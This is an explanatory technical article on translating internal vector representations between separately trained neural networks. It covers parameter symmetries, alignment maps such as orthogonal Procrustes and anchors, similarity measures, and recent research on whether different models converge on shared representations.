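# Translating between the internal representations of different AI systems, and what enforced agreement does to their content

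## What does it mean to translate one AI system's internal state into another's?

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers a layer outputs are called its activations. For a given input, they form a vector, which is the layer's representation of that input and can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per activation. In a language model, the input is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), the output is a probability for every possible next token, and nearly everything in between is vectors. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *The Latent Space*, a survey of computation in these vectors, that a single coordinate usually has no straightforward human meaning.

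Translating an internal state means converting the vector that one system produces for an input into a vector that a second system could use in place of its own. For example, a firm that replaces the model behind its image search could convert millions of stored vectors instead of recomputing them, and two language models working on the same task could exchange internal states instead of text. But every translation requires the two systems to agree in some respect, and that requirement can change the content that passes between them.

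### Why the coordinates differ

In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) imagines two image classifiers that train on the same pictures and reach similar accuracy. One encodes "fluffy Persian cat" as a vector of 512 numbers beginning 0.82, −0.34, 0.91, and the other uses 2048 numbers beginning −0.47, 0.65, −0.23. Because the vectors have different numbers of dimensions, one can't be subtracted from the other. Representations with the same number of dimensions can still be incompatible. Maiorca shows this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, trained five separate times on handwritten digits. Fitting a two-dimensional projection to each run separately gives five nearly identical pictures, with the same clusters in the same arrangement, but reusing the first run's projection on the others gives a jumble.

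A network with two hidden units is enough to show the cause. It receives two inputs, and its output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' activations. The table shows this network and three altered copies of it.

| Network | Vector for input 1 | Vector for input 2 | Output weights | Outputs | Cosine between the two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (2, 5) | 11, 17 | 0.60 |
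| Units swapped | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | (5, 2) | 11, 17 | 0.60 |
| First unit times ten | (30, 1) | (10, 3) | (0.2, 5) | 11, 17 | 0.97 |
| Quarter turn | (−1, 3) | (−3, 1) | (−5, 2) | 11, 17 | 0.60 |

The outputs never change, because an opposite change in the weights applied to the hidden vector cancels each change to the vector itself. Yet for input 1, the original and rotated vectors are perpendicular. Training is based on the outputs, so it doesn't favor one row of the table over another, and the random starting weights largely determine which row a network ends up with.

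The function between a network's layers determines which of these freedoms it has. Units can be swapped whenever they all apply the same function. Rescaling works for ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, because multiplying its input by ten multiplies its output by ten. Rescaling fails for the S-shaped functions sigmoid and tanh. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) gives d! orderings and d independent positive scale factors for a ReLU layer of d units. For 512 units, the number of orderings has more than 1,100 digits. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) note in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* that a tanh layer allows sign flips, and that a layer with no nonlinear function allows any invertible matrix.

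A ReLU unit can never output the −1 that the quarter turn produces, but a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, does allow such a rotation. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) shows that an orthogonal map (a rotation or reflection) of this stream leaves the model's output unchanged. The ReLU-like functions sit inside the layers, and the weights can undo the rotation before those functions act and restore it afterwards. According to *ARO* (2026), the same rotation must be applied to every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it, including the input embeddings and the output head. The normalisation step between layers must also tolerate rotation. RMSNorm does, because it only divides a vector by its root-mean-square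 size. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out one direction, so a LayerNorm model must first be rewritten in an equivalent RMSNorm form, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Attention heads allow more than rotations and reflections. A head uses its queries and keys only through their product, so any invertible matrix may act on one if its inverse acts on the other, and stored keys therefore have arbitrary coordinates of their own.

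The last column of the table shows that swaps and rotations preserve the angle between the two inputs, while rescaling one unit nearly closes it. So what a network computes does not determine even the relations among its representations. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens in networks with one hidden layer. Spare units can carry features that cancel in the output, duplicate an existing feature, or split its computation unequally, and each of these changes the table of similarities between inputs. The paper constructs pairs of networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated similarity tables, and pairs that compute different functions but have highly correlated tables. How similar separately trained systems are in practice therefore has to be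 measured.

### Translations, and how to score them

System A represents an input x as a vector a(x), and system B represents it as b(x). A translation is a function T from A's space to B's, ideally with T(a(x)) = b(x) for every x. Paired examples are inputs run through both systems, so we know which two vectors belong together. In the table, the two pairs (3, 1) → (−1, 3) and (1, 3) → (−3, 1) determine a single linear map, the quarter turn. One pair alone would fit infinitely many linear maps.

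Without such a map, comparisons between systems have no meaning, as Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*. They study models with an image encoder and a text encoder, which learn to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The training loss depends only on products between vectors of the same model. Rotating both encoders together leaves the loss unchanged, so a product between one model's vector and another's depends on the arbitrary orientation each model reached in training. Moschella (2024), in *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, distinguishes two solutions, translating directly from one space into the other and projecting both into a common one. Both require fitting maps, and several methods exist for doing so.

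Four scores recur in this literature, and they can disagree badly.

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). It is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at a right angle, and it ignores length. It overstates similarity when a system's vectors share a large common component. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98 even if the second coordinate holds all the information. Gupta and colleagues therefore subtract each model's average vector before computing the cosine.

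Explained variance, or R², compares the translation's squared error with the error of always guessing B's average vector b̄:

R² = 1 − Σ‖b(x) − T(a(x))‖² / Σ‖b(x) − b̄‖²

R² is 1 for a perfect translation, 0 for one that does no better than always predicting the average of B's vectors, and negative for one that does worse. Unlike cosine similarity, R² is sensitive to errors in vector length. If B's vectors average to zero and T returns the correct vectors scaled to a tenth of their length, every cosine similarity is 1 but R² is 0.19.

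Rank-1 retrieval, or Recall@1, is the fraction of inputs x for which A's translated vector is closer to B's vector for x than to B's vector for any other input in a gallery. The correct vector only has to be closer than the others, so the score depends on how many others there are and how similar they are to one another, and it means little without the rate that guessing would achieve.

Downstream accuracy measures how useful a translated vector is for a task. Researchers feed the vector into a classifier built for B, or into B's own later layers (a procedure called stitching), and measure the combination's accuracy. This score matters most to someone who wants a working system, but it is narrow evidence about content, since a digit classifier can be just as accurate when the translation has dropped the slant of the handwriting.

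Any of these scores must be measured on inputs that were not used to fit the map, because a map with enough free parameters can memorise its examples. Even limited use of the test inputs can raise a score. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) places five models in one space and measures retrieval accuracy between them, where chance is 0.031. A first version used the test inputs in a preliminary compression step, though not in fitting the rotations, and that alone raised the measured accuracy by 0.007 to 0.019.

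### What "agreement" can mean

The most direct sense is a match with the target: T(a(x)) lies close to b(x). Checking it takes paired examples.

Consistency is a condition on the maps alone. Let S be a translation from B back to A. Round-trip consistency, often called cycle consistency, holds when S(T(a)) = a, so translating to B and back returns the starting vector. Path consistency involves a third system C and holds when translating from A to B and then from B to C gives the same vector as translating from A to C directly. Neither condition involves b(x), so anyone can impose them without paired examples, but meeting them does not guarantee that the translation of A's state matches b(x).

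Two systems can instead share a code. Each has its own map into a common space, and the systems agree when both maps send the same input to the same point. The five models above were fitted to such a space by rotating each model's representations towards the average of all five, so the common space is not any one model's own.

The methods described so far leave the systems unchanged. Another approach trains the networks to match by adding a term to the loss that pushes their representations together as they learn. The representations therefore change along with the translation between them, and finding out what the added term did requires training a second copy of the networks without it.

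Each kind of agreement can be either discovered or enforced, and the same score is weaker evidence about the models when the agreement was enforced. Gupta and colleagues fitted an orthogonal map between two models using only images, then found that it also aligned the models' text vectors. This alignment would have been weaker evidence if the fitting objective had included text.

Two representations can agree in one sense without agreeing in others. In *What Makes a Latent Space Shared?*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) trained a model of human movement with separate input stages for different data formats and a shared core. In one control, two input stages received identical movements. Comparing the resulting vectors directly found the right match only 5.9 to 17.7 percent of the time. Linear maps fitted on 20,942 pairs raised retrieval on new movements above 99.6 percent, so the vectors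 already corresponded but in different coordinates. Training with a round-trip penalty made this correspondence easier to recover by fitting but left direct retrieval near zero. The model is small and its domain is narrow, but the result shows that a shared core does not guarantee shared coordinates.

### What enforced agreement can distort

Suppose now that a designer imposes one of these conditions. The content can suffer in at least four ways.

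Translation can change the geometry of a representation. In the models that Gupta and colleagues studied, pictures and captions occupy separate regions of the space even when they match. For CLIP, a widely used model, they show that shifting one region onto the other to close the gap distorts the arrangement of the vectors and sharply lowers classification accuracy. *Multi-Way Representation Alignment* (2026) treats this as a trade-off. Its method bends a shared space to bring the systems' vectors closer together, but adds a penalty for straying from the geometry that rotations alone would give. Altered geometry need not mean lost information. For example, dividing by ten undoes the tenfold rescaling in the table. The harm comes when a later step relies on distances or angles, as a nearest-neighbour search does.

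Requiring two systems' representations to match can remove private content, meaning content that only one of them carries. For example, an aerial photograph records the colour of a roof, which a street map of the same block omits. If the photograph and the map must receive the same code, that code can contain only information found in both, so it leaves out the colour.

Information can also survive translation in a form that people cannot see. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained one image translator to turn aerial photographs into maps and another to turn maps back into photographs, using about 1,000 of each. The training required the maps to look real and the photographs to be recoverable from them. These requirements conflict because a map cannot show everything in a photograph, yet the trained system met both, and its reconstructions were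 nearly perfect. On one white roof, it restored a pattern of black dots exactly, although the map showed plain grey there. The map stored the detail in a faint, fine-grained signal. Adding noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 damaged the reconstruction almost as much as any amount of noise could, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed it.

A translation can be consistent and still wrong. Suppose A and B both represent cats at (1, 0) and dogs at (−1, 0), in equal numbers, and T flips the sign of the first coordinate, turning every cat into a dog. If the translation back flips the sign again, every vector returns exactly to its starting point, and the translated vectors have the same distribution as B's own. More generally, take any correct pair T and S, and any reshuffling P of B's space that leaves the overall distribution of points unchanged. Replacing T with P∘T and S with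 S∘P⁻¹ preserves the round trip, because S∘P⁻¹∘P∘T = S∘T. Path consistency also survives if every map into B gets the same P and every map out of B gets its inverse. Consistency checks therefore cannot detect this kind of error, though paired examples would reveal it immediately. Brito and colleagues identify such a reshuffling in their own model, where each entrance could in principle reorder its coordinates and flip some signs without affecting the basic training loss.

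These failures are connected. In the map example, a rule against losing anything and a rule about appearances together caused the roof colour to be hidden, whereas a looser rule might have allowed it to be lost. The central question is therefore which kinds of enforced agreement cause which distortions.

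## How alike are the representations of separately trained systems?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data, for different objectives and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Most of the research on how similar separately trained systems are in practice concerns this claim. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave. Photographs and sentences are like shadows cast by the same world, and a network that learns enough from either should end up representing that world.

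### The nearest-neighbour measure

Two systems can be compared without fitting a map by looking at the relations among each system's vectors. Huh and colleagues did this with mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each of n inputs, they listed the k inputs whose vectors lie closest to its own in each system, then counted the inputs that appear on both lists. Dividing by k and averaging over all inputs gives a score between 0 and 1, and unrelated systems score about k/n. Rotating a space doesn't change the lists, so the score doesn't depend on the space's arbitrary orientation. To compare a vision model with a language model, they gave each picture to the first and its caption to the second.

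Language models that predicted text better overlapped more with vision models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia (k = 10). Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on many tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. Huh and colleagues also cited as support earlier successes in stitching and in translation without paired examples. But the overlap between vision and language reached only 0.16, where chance is about 0.01, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference.

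Their theoretical argument assumes a world of discrete events that every kind of sensor records without loss. A network learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations drawn at random. At its optimum, the dot product of two vectors is, up to a constant,

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

which measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. Lossless recording doesn't alter those frequencies, so every sensor leads to the same table of dot products. Real captions and pictures do lose information. Huh and colleagues acknowledged this, and suggested that the information two inputs share caps the agreement between their representations. More detailed captions did raise their scores.

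### Why larger networks score higher by chance

Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses the sizes of the relations as well as their order. Subtract each system's average vector, then tabulate the dot products between all pairs of inputs, giving tables K for A and L for B. CKA is the cosine between the two tables:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Rotating a space or scaling it uniformly leaves CKA unchanged, while rescaling a single unit generally changes it.

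*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that CKA rises with a network's width even when two representations have nothing in common. If two systems each assign n inputs random vectors with d independent coordinates, each vector's dot product with itself is about d, while its products with other vectors are much smaller and vary in sign. The diagonals of the two systems' tables of dot products therefore match regardless of the inputs, and CKA is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.8. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers this chance level but doesn't eliminate it. The chance level of k-nearest-neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) at any width.

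Greater depth also inflates similarity scores. Researchers don't know which layers should correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. A 24-layer and a 32-layer network give 768 comparisons, and the highest of 768 noisy scores will be well above the average. Larger networks tend to be both wider and deeper, so similarity scores can rise with size even if the representations aren't converging.

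Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring what the same procedure yields when the correspondence between inputs is destroyed:

1. Score every pair of layers and keep the highest score.
2. Shuffle the inputs of system B, so that each picture is matched with some random caption. Use the same shuffle for all of B's layers, score every pair again and keep the highest.
3. Repeat the shuffling a few hundred times. The resulting scores form the null distribution.
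4. Pool the real score with the shuffled ones and set a threshold at the 95th percentile.
5. Report (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or zero if the score is below the threshold.

Shuffling doesn't change either system's width, depth or internal geometry, so the threshold includes any similarity these produce by chance. For example, a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.55 becomes 0.11, and an overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.14.

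### What survives the correction

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the original 1,024 pictures. Linear CKA's correlation with language-model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only close pairs showed no agreement after calibration, so the models agreed on which inputs are near each other but not on how near. They therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They report little evidence of global convergence, but this does not rule it out, and linear CKA still correlated with capability after calibration.

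*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) pointed out a confound in the contrast between local and global measures. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so either difference could explain the results. The paper added a global measure that ignores distances. It builds a minimum spanning tree for each system, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counts the links that the two trees share. All 204 model pairs shared significantly more links than chance after calibration, and larger models generally shared more.

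This is weaker evidence of global agreement than it sounds. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each point to its nearest neighbour, and each link can be the nearest-neighbour link for at most two points, so at least half of the tree consists of nearest-neighbour links. The 0.968 correlation between the two measures across model pairs is therefore unsurprising.

The result on distances is more informative. You et al. kept the shared neighbours but gave each one less weight the more the two systems disagreed about its distance. A mild penalty left 85.6 percent of the local score, a penalty ten times stricter left 39.2 percent, and one a hundred times stricter left 5.8 percent. The spanning-tree score fell almost in parallel. The method guarantees some fall in the scores, but the advantage of larger models also shrank as the penalty grew, which the method does not guarantee.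 As a rough estimate, all three percentages fit an average disagreement of 15 to 20 percent in the distance to a shared neighbour.

### Neighbourhoods in a denser gallery

All of these results are based on 1,024 pictures. With so few, a car's ten nearest neighbours may just be whatever other vehicles are in the collection. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the same queries but searched for neighbours among 1 million and then 15 million items. In a large collection, a vision model can find cars in the same pose while a language model finds captions about the same make of car, so the two models can have different neighbours even though both sets are reasonable.

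The overlap between DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. Overlap between models that process the same kind of input stayed between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection doesn't by itself eliminate agreement. When Koepke and colleagues kept k at 1 percent of the collection as it grew, the overlap between vision and language models remained stable. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 percent, so the "local" neighbourhoods that survived calibration are fairly broad regions. Similarly, at 1 million items, the advantage of stronger language models disappeared at k = 10 and returned when k was 1 percent of the collection.

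Poor captions don't explain the gap. Koepke and colleagues used a language model to write descriptions of about 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They compared vision-language agreement with the agreement between two vision models. Agreement stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words. Vision-language agreement reached 83 to 92 percent of the vision-only level when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58 percent when measured by representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the rankings of all pairwise distances.

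Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share coarse categories but arrange the fine detail differently. Their measurements support this less clearly than the results from large collections do. Within single categories, RSA reached 77 to 85 percent of the vision-only level, about the same as between category averages (0.79, against a vision-only level of 0.94). The shortfall was largest when all distances were ranked together.

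They also tested whether newer language models continue the original trend. On science, mathematics, logic and general-knowledge benchmarks, the lines fitted to the 2024 models predicted the newer models' overlap less accurately than their average overlap would, with R² between −1.75 and −0.58. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to plain text prediction.

### Replies in defence of the hypothesis

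Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the trend depends on the captions. For 21 language models, they correlated each model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, with its overlap with a newer vision model. The correlation was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed human-written ones. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so clean, visual content seems to matter more than length. Mathematics scores showed no significant correlation with overlap. With good captions, overlap between separately trained vision and language models exceeded 0.3. This was higher than between CLIP's own image and text encoders, but well below the 0.5 or so the researchers found between models that take the same kind of input. These tests again used 1,024 items and k =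 10, so they count against the claim that the trend has stalled but not against the results from denser collections.

Another defence makes the hypothesis depend on how the systems are trained. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, study networks that learn to give similar vectors to two views of the same thing. They prove that, under idealised conditions, such networks agree up to a rotation if their training pairs connect the same states of the world. Two captions of one scene make a good pair, but two fragments of one caption also share its wording, which no picture contains. They also show that next-token prediction, the training objective of language models, determines even the ideal solution only up to an invertible linear map.

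Their experiments support the view that the pairs matter. A text encoder with 109 million parameters, trained on several descriptions of each of 940 million web pictures, reached an overlap of 0.184 with DINOv2 on the original Wikipedia test. The best language model they tested, with 72 billion parameters, reached 0.154. The text encoder never processed a picture, but visual information reached it indirectly, because its training texts were grouped by picture and an image-captioning model had written many of them. If Balestriero and LeCun are right, scale alone is an inefficient way to increase agreement.

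### Agreement between models of the same kind

Two language models have much more in common. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.90 among language models and 0.86 among vision models, but only 0.44 among models of three-dimensional point clouds. High values like these can mislead even when width isn't the cause. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random, untrained weights had a CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Untrained networks of similar design still turn similar inputs into similar vectors, and shuffling the inputs can't remove this effect because the resemblance depends on the inputs. The effect is absent between pictures and text, where Balestriero and LeCun's untrained text encoder overlapped with a vision model exactly at chance.

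*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) avoids the problem by comparing, for each of 1,456 words, the direction in a layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. In untrained models, these directions wouldn't match because they depend on random numbers drawn separately for each model. Across 23 trained language models from five families, CKA corrected for the diagonal effect averaged 0.78 between families in late layers, compared with 0.002 when the word labels were shuffled. This is strong evidence that training itself produces a shared arrangement, at least for how language models use common words.

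### Neighbours without exact vectors

For translation, shared nearest neighbours are less useful than shared distances. Suppose system A places four inputs at 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line, and system B places them at 0, 1, 4 and 20. Every input has the same nearest neighbour in both systems. The best straight-line map from A to B sends the third input to about 7 instead of 4, but each translated input is still closest to its correct point in B, so retrieval is perfect. Now suppose there is a fifth input, which A places at 4 and B at 6, and the map is not refitted. The two systems still agree on all nearest neighbours, but the third input's translation is now closer to 6 than to 4, so retrieval returns the wrong input. A curved map could fit every point exactly, but determining it would take more paired examples.

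Rotations preserve distances, so if the distances in A and B differ, no rotation can map one exactly onto the other, though an exact linear or curved map could still exist. No map from A can supply information that only B represents.

Balestriero and LeCun's photograph experiments show that a rotation can match pictures to their captions without bringing their vectors close together. They fitted a rotation between DINOv2 and a text encoder trained on several captions per picture. The right caption then ranked first among 1,000 candidates for 24.6 percent of pictures. On a scale where an exact match scores 0 and unrelated vectors score 64, the squared error left by the best rotation was 33.5 for this encoder and 40.3 for one trained on next-token prediction.

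Translation looks more promising between language models. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on some words and used it to carry the directions for other words into a second model. Adding those directions steered the second model's output 92 percent as well as adding directions from the best unrestricted linear map. That figure compares two translations, so it doesn't show that either recovers the second model's own vectors.

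## How is a translation fitted from inputs that both systems have processed?

To fit a translation, researchers run the same n inputs through both systems. A's vectors become the rows of a matrix X, and B's vectors, in the same order, become the rows of Y. The researchers then choose the map that brings the rows of X closest to the rows of Y, usually in total squared error. The main choice is how flexible the map can be. A rotation can correct only a difference in orientation, whereas a neural network can fit almost any correspondence, including an accidental one.

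### Finding the best rotation

An orthogonal map multiplies each row vector x by a square matrix Q with QᵀQ = I, which preserves all lengths and angles. Finding the Q that minimises ‖XQ − Y‖², the sum of the squared errors, is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, named after a bandit in Greek myth who stretched or trimmed his guests to fit a bed. It has an exact solution:

1. Expand the error into ‖XQ‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY), where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Because Q preserves lengths, ‖XQ‖² equals ‖X‖² for every Q. Minimising the error therefore means maximising tr(QᵀXᵀY).
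2. Compute the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ. Here U and V are orthogonal, and Σ is a diagonal matrix whose entries σ₁, σ₂, … are never negative. Every matrix has such a decomposition.
3. Reorder the product inside the trace, which doesn't change its value. This gives tr(ZΣ) = z₁₁σ₁ + z₂₂σ₂ + …, where Z = VᵀQᵀU. Z is a product of orthogonal matrices and so is orthogonal itself, which means that none of its entries can exceed 1.
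4. The sum is therefore largest when Z is the identity matrix, and solving for Q gives Q = UVᵀ.

The error that remains is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(σ₁ + σ₂ + …).

For example, suppose A represents two inputs as (2, 0) and (0, 1), and B represents them as (0, 2) and (−1, 0). Then XᵀY has rows (0, 4) and (−1, 0). In its decomposition, U has rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), the singular values are 4 and 1, and Vᵀ has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying U by Vᵀ gives Q, a quarter turn with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Q sends (2, 0) to (0, 2) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0), which matches B's representations exactly, so the error formula gives 5 + 5 − 2(4 + 1) = 0.

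Exchanging X and Y transposes XᵀY, so the best rotation from B to A is VUᵀ, the inverse of Q. Rotations fitted in both directions on the same pairs are therefore always round-trip consistent, even if both translate badly. Generalised Procrustes analysis extends the method to more than two systems by rotating each system's representations towards a common average.

### What a freer map can fit

A linear map replaces Q with any matrix W. Least squares gives the best W as (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY, provided XᵀX has an inverse. An affine map also adds a constant vector, which corrects for a difference between the systems' centres. Subtracting each system's average vector before fitting has the same effect, so a rotation can be combined with a shift that maps x to (x − x̄)Q + ȳ. A nonlinear map, usually a small neural network, can also bend the space. No formula gives the best nonlinear map, so training has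 to search for it.

| Map | Free parameters in 512 dimensions | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 130,816 | Orientation |
| Linear | 262,144 | Orientation, unequal stretching, changed angles |
| Affine | 262,656 | The same, and a different centre |
| Nonlinear | Depends on the network | The same, and curvature |

A linear map's extra freedom can help or do harm, depending on why the two systems differ. Suppose B had represented the second input as (−3, 0) instead of (−1, 0). The best rotation is still the quarter turn, which now misses the second target by 2. The best linear map has rows (0, 1) and (−3, 0) and hits both targets by tripling one direction. If B really does scale that direction by three, the linear map is right. If the −3 was peculiar to that one input, the map wrongly applies the tripling to every other input. For example, it sends (1, 1) and (1, −1), which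 are perpendicular in A, to (−3, 1) and (3, 1). The cosine between these is −0.8, so the map makes two unrelated inputs nearly opposite.

A more flexible map is also more likely to fit well by accident. In 512 dimensions, a linear map can send any 512 linearly independent vectors to any 512 targets, so it would fit perfectly even if B's vectors were shuffled. Ridge regression reduces this problem by penalising large entries in W. A rotation can fit shuffled targets perfectly only if their lengths and the angles between them happen to match those of the input vectors.

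When the two spaces have different numbers of dimensions, a square matrix can't map one directly to the other. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, pad the shorter vectors with zeros until the lengths match. Gupta and colleagues use a rectangular matrix that preserves lengths and angles when mapping from the smaller space to the larger one. They used it to align a 512-dimensional version of the image-text model CLIP with a 768-dimensional one, and classification accuracy remained high. With either method, the translated vectors fill only a 512-dimensional slice of the larger space, so the translation can't reproduce anything B encodes in the other 256 directions. A map in the opposite direction has to discard 256 dimensions, so translating from the larger space to the smaller one and back can't recover every vector exactly, although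 a round trip starting in the smaller space can.

### Anchors and direct translation

An earlier method gives two systems common coordinates without fitting a map. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, choose k inputs as anchors and describe every other input by its cosine similarity to each of them:

r(x) = (cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(aₖ)))

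where e(x) is the system's own vector for x. Both systems use the same anchors, so the seventh number is the similarity to the seventh anchor in each.

As in the two-unit network of the first section, rotations leave these cosines unchanged, but rescaling a single unit changes them. Shifting the whole space also changes them, so the method works best on spaces centred near zero.

Moschella and colleagues tested the idea on FastText and Word2Vec, two collections of word vectors trained on different text. Across about 20,000 shared words, the average cosine between a word's two original vectors was 0.01. Replacing each vector with its similarities to 300 randomly chosen anchor words raised the average to 0.86. Searching one collection for a word from the other then usually returned the word itself, with a mean reciprocal rank (1 if the right answer always comes first) of 0.94 in one direction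 and 0.98 in the other. The two collections agreed much less on each word's neighbours. The reported overlap scores of 0.34 and 0.39 correspond to sharing five or six of the ten nearest.

A classifier trained on B's vectors takes B's coordinates as input, so anyone who wants to use anchor similarities has to train a new classifier on them. Maiorca and colleagues avoided this by using the anchors as paired examples to fit a map from A to B, then feeding the mapped vectors to B's existing classifier. *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection* (Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues, 2024) later combined the two approaches. It uses A's anchors to convert a vector into similarities, then inverts the matrix of B's anchors to convert those similarities into B's coordinates.

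The 2023 experiments paired six image encoders with one another and seven text encoders with one another. For each pair, a linear classifier trained on one encoder's vectors received translated vectors from the other. There were about as many anchors as dimensions. The table gives average accuracies for four of the tasks.

| Task | Classifier's own encoder | No translation | Anchor similarities | Linear | Affine | Orthogonal |
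|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| TREC (types of question) | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

All three fitted maps did far better than anchor similarities. The orthogonal and affine maps came close to the accuracy of the classifier's own encoder, and the differences between these two maps were small compared with the variation across encoder pairs.

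The affine map consistently beat the linear one, probably because the two were fitted differently. Before fitting, Maiorca and colleagues rescaled every coordinate to average zero across the anchors. The best constant shift in a least-squares fit is then zero, so being able to add a shift gave the affine map no real advantage. They computed the linear map with the exact formula and trained the affine map gradually. With about as many anchors as dimensions, the exact formula fits the noise in the anchors as well as the pattern, and gradual training probably stopped before fitting as much of the noise. Constraining the map to be a rotation also works better during fitting than afterwards. Converting the fitted linear map into an orthogonal one gave 0.57 on TREC, compared with 0.79 for Procrustes.

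### One rotation for images and text

Rotations work well between models that learn to match pictures with captions. As the first section described, Gupta and colleagues fitted a rotation between two such models on images alone and found that it also aligned their text vectors. They tested three pairs: two versions of CLIP trained on different data, CLIP with SigLIP, and CLIP with FLAVA. On photographs of 37 breeds of cat and dog, the average cosine between translated and actual image vectors rose from near 0 to between 0.8 and 0.9. Photographs of 10 to 15 breeds were enough to fit a map that worked almost as well on the other breeds. The same map worked on Caltech-101, a collection of images of everyday objects, after they recalculated the average vectors.

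The translation subtracts A's average vector, rotates the result, and adds B's average, so some of the final cosine may come from B's average alone. For texts, it uses the two models' average text vectors, so the text result doesn't depend only on images. Leaving the averages out had little effect on whether a translated vector was matched to the right class. The evidence is therefore stronger for matching classes than for reproducing exact vectors, and Gupta and colleagues say they haven't established gains for fine-grained retrieval.

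They also give a mathematical argument for why a rotation should work. Let f(x) be A's vector for an image and f̃(x) be B's. Suppose both models give the same dot product between every image and each of d texts, where d is the number of dimensions. Write A's vectors for these texts as the rows of G and B's as the rows of H. Then G f(x) = H f̃(x) for every image, and if H has an inverse,

f̃(x) = H⁻¹G f(x).

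The matrix H⁻¹G is the same for all images, so the two models differ by a linear map. Both models scale every vector to length 1, so the map must preserve the length of every image vector. Only an orthogonal map can do that if the image vectors point in enough different directions, which requires at least d(d + 1)/2 images. In 512 dimensions that is 131,328 images, more than any of the five test collections contains. The dot products of real models also match only approximately. The argument therefore makes an orthogonal map plausible, but how close the models come to one has to be measured experimentally.

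The same reasoning explains why the image map also works for text, and why a map not constrained to be orthogonal might not. If images go through a matrix M, texts must go through the inverse of its transpose to keep the dot products unchanged. For an orthogonal matrix, the inverse of the transpose is the matrix itself, so the same map works for both. But if M triples the component of images along some direction, that component of texts must be cut to a third, and applying M would triple it instead.

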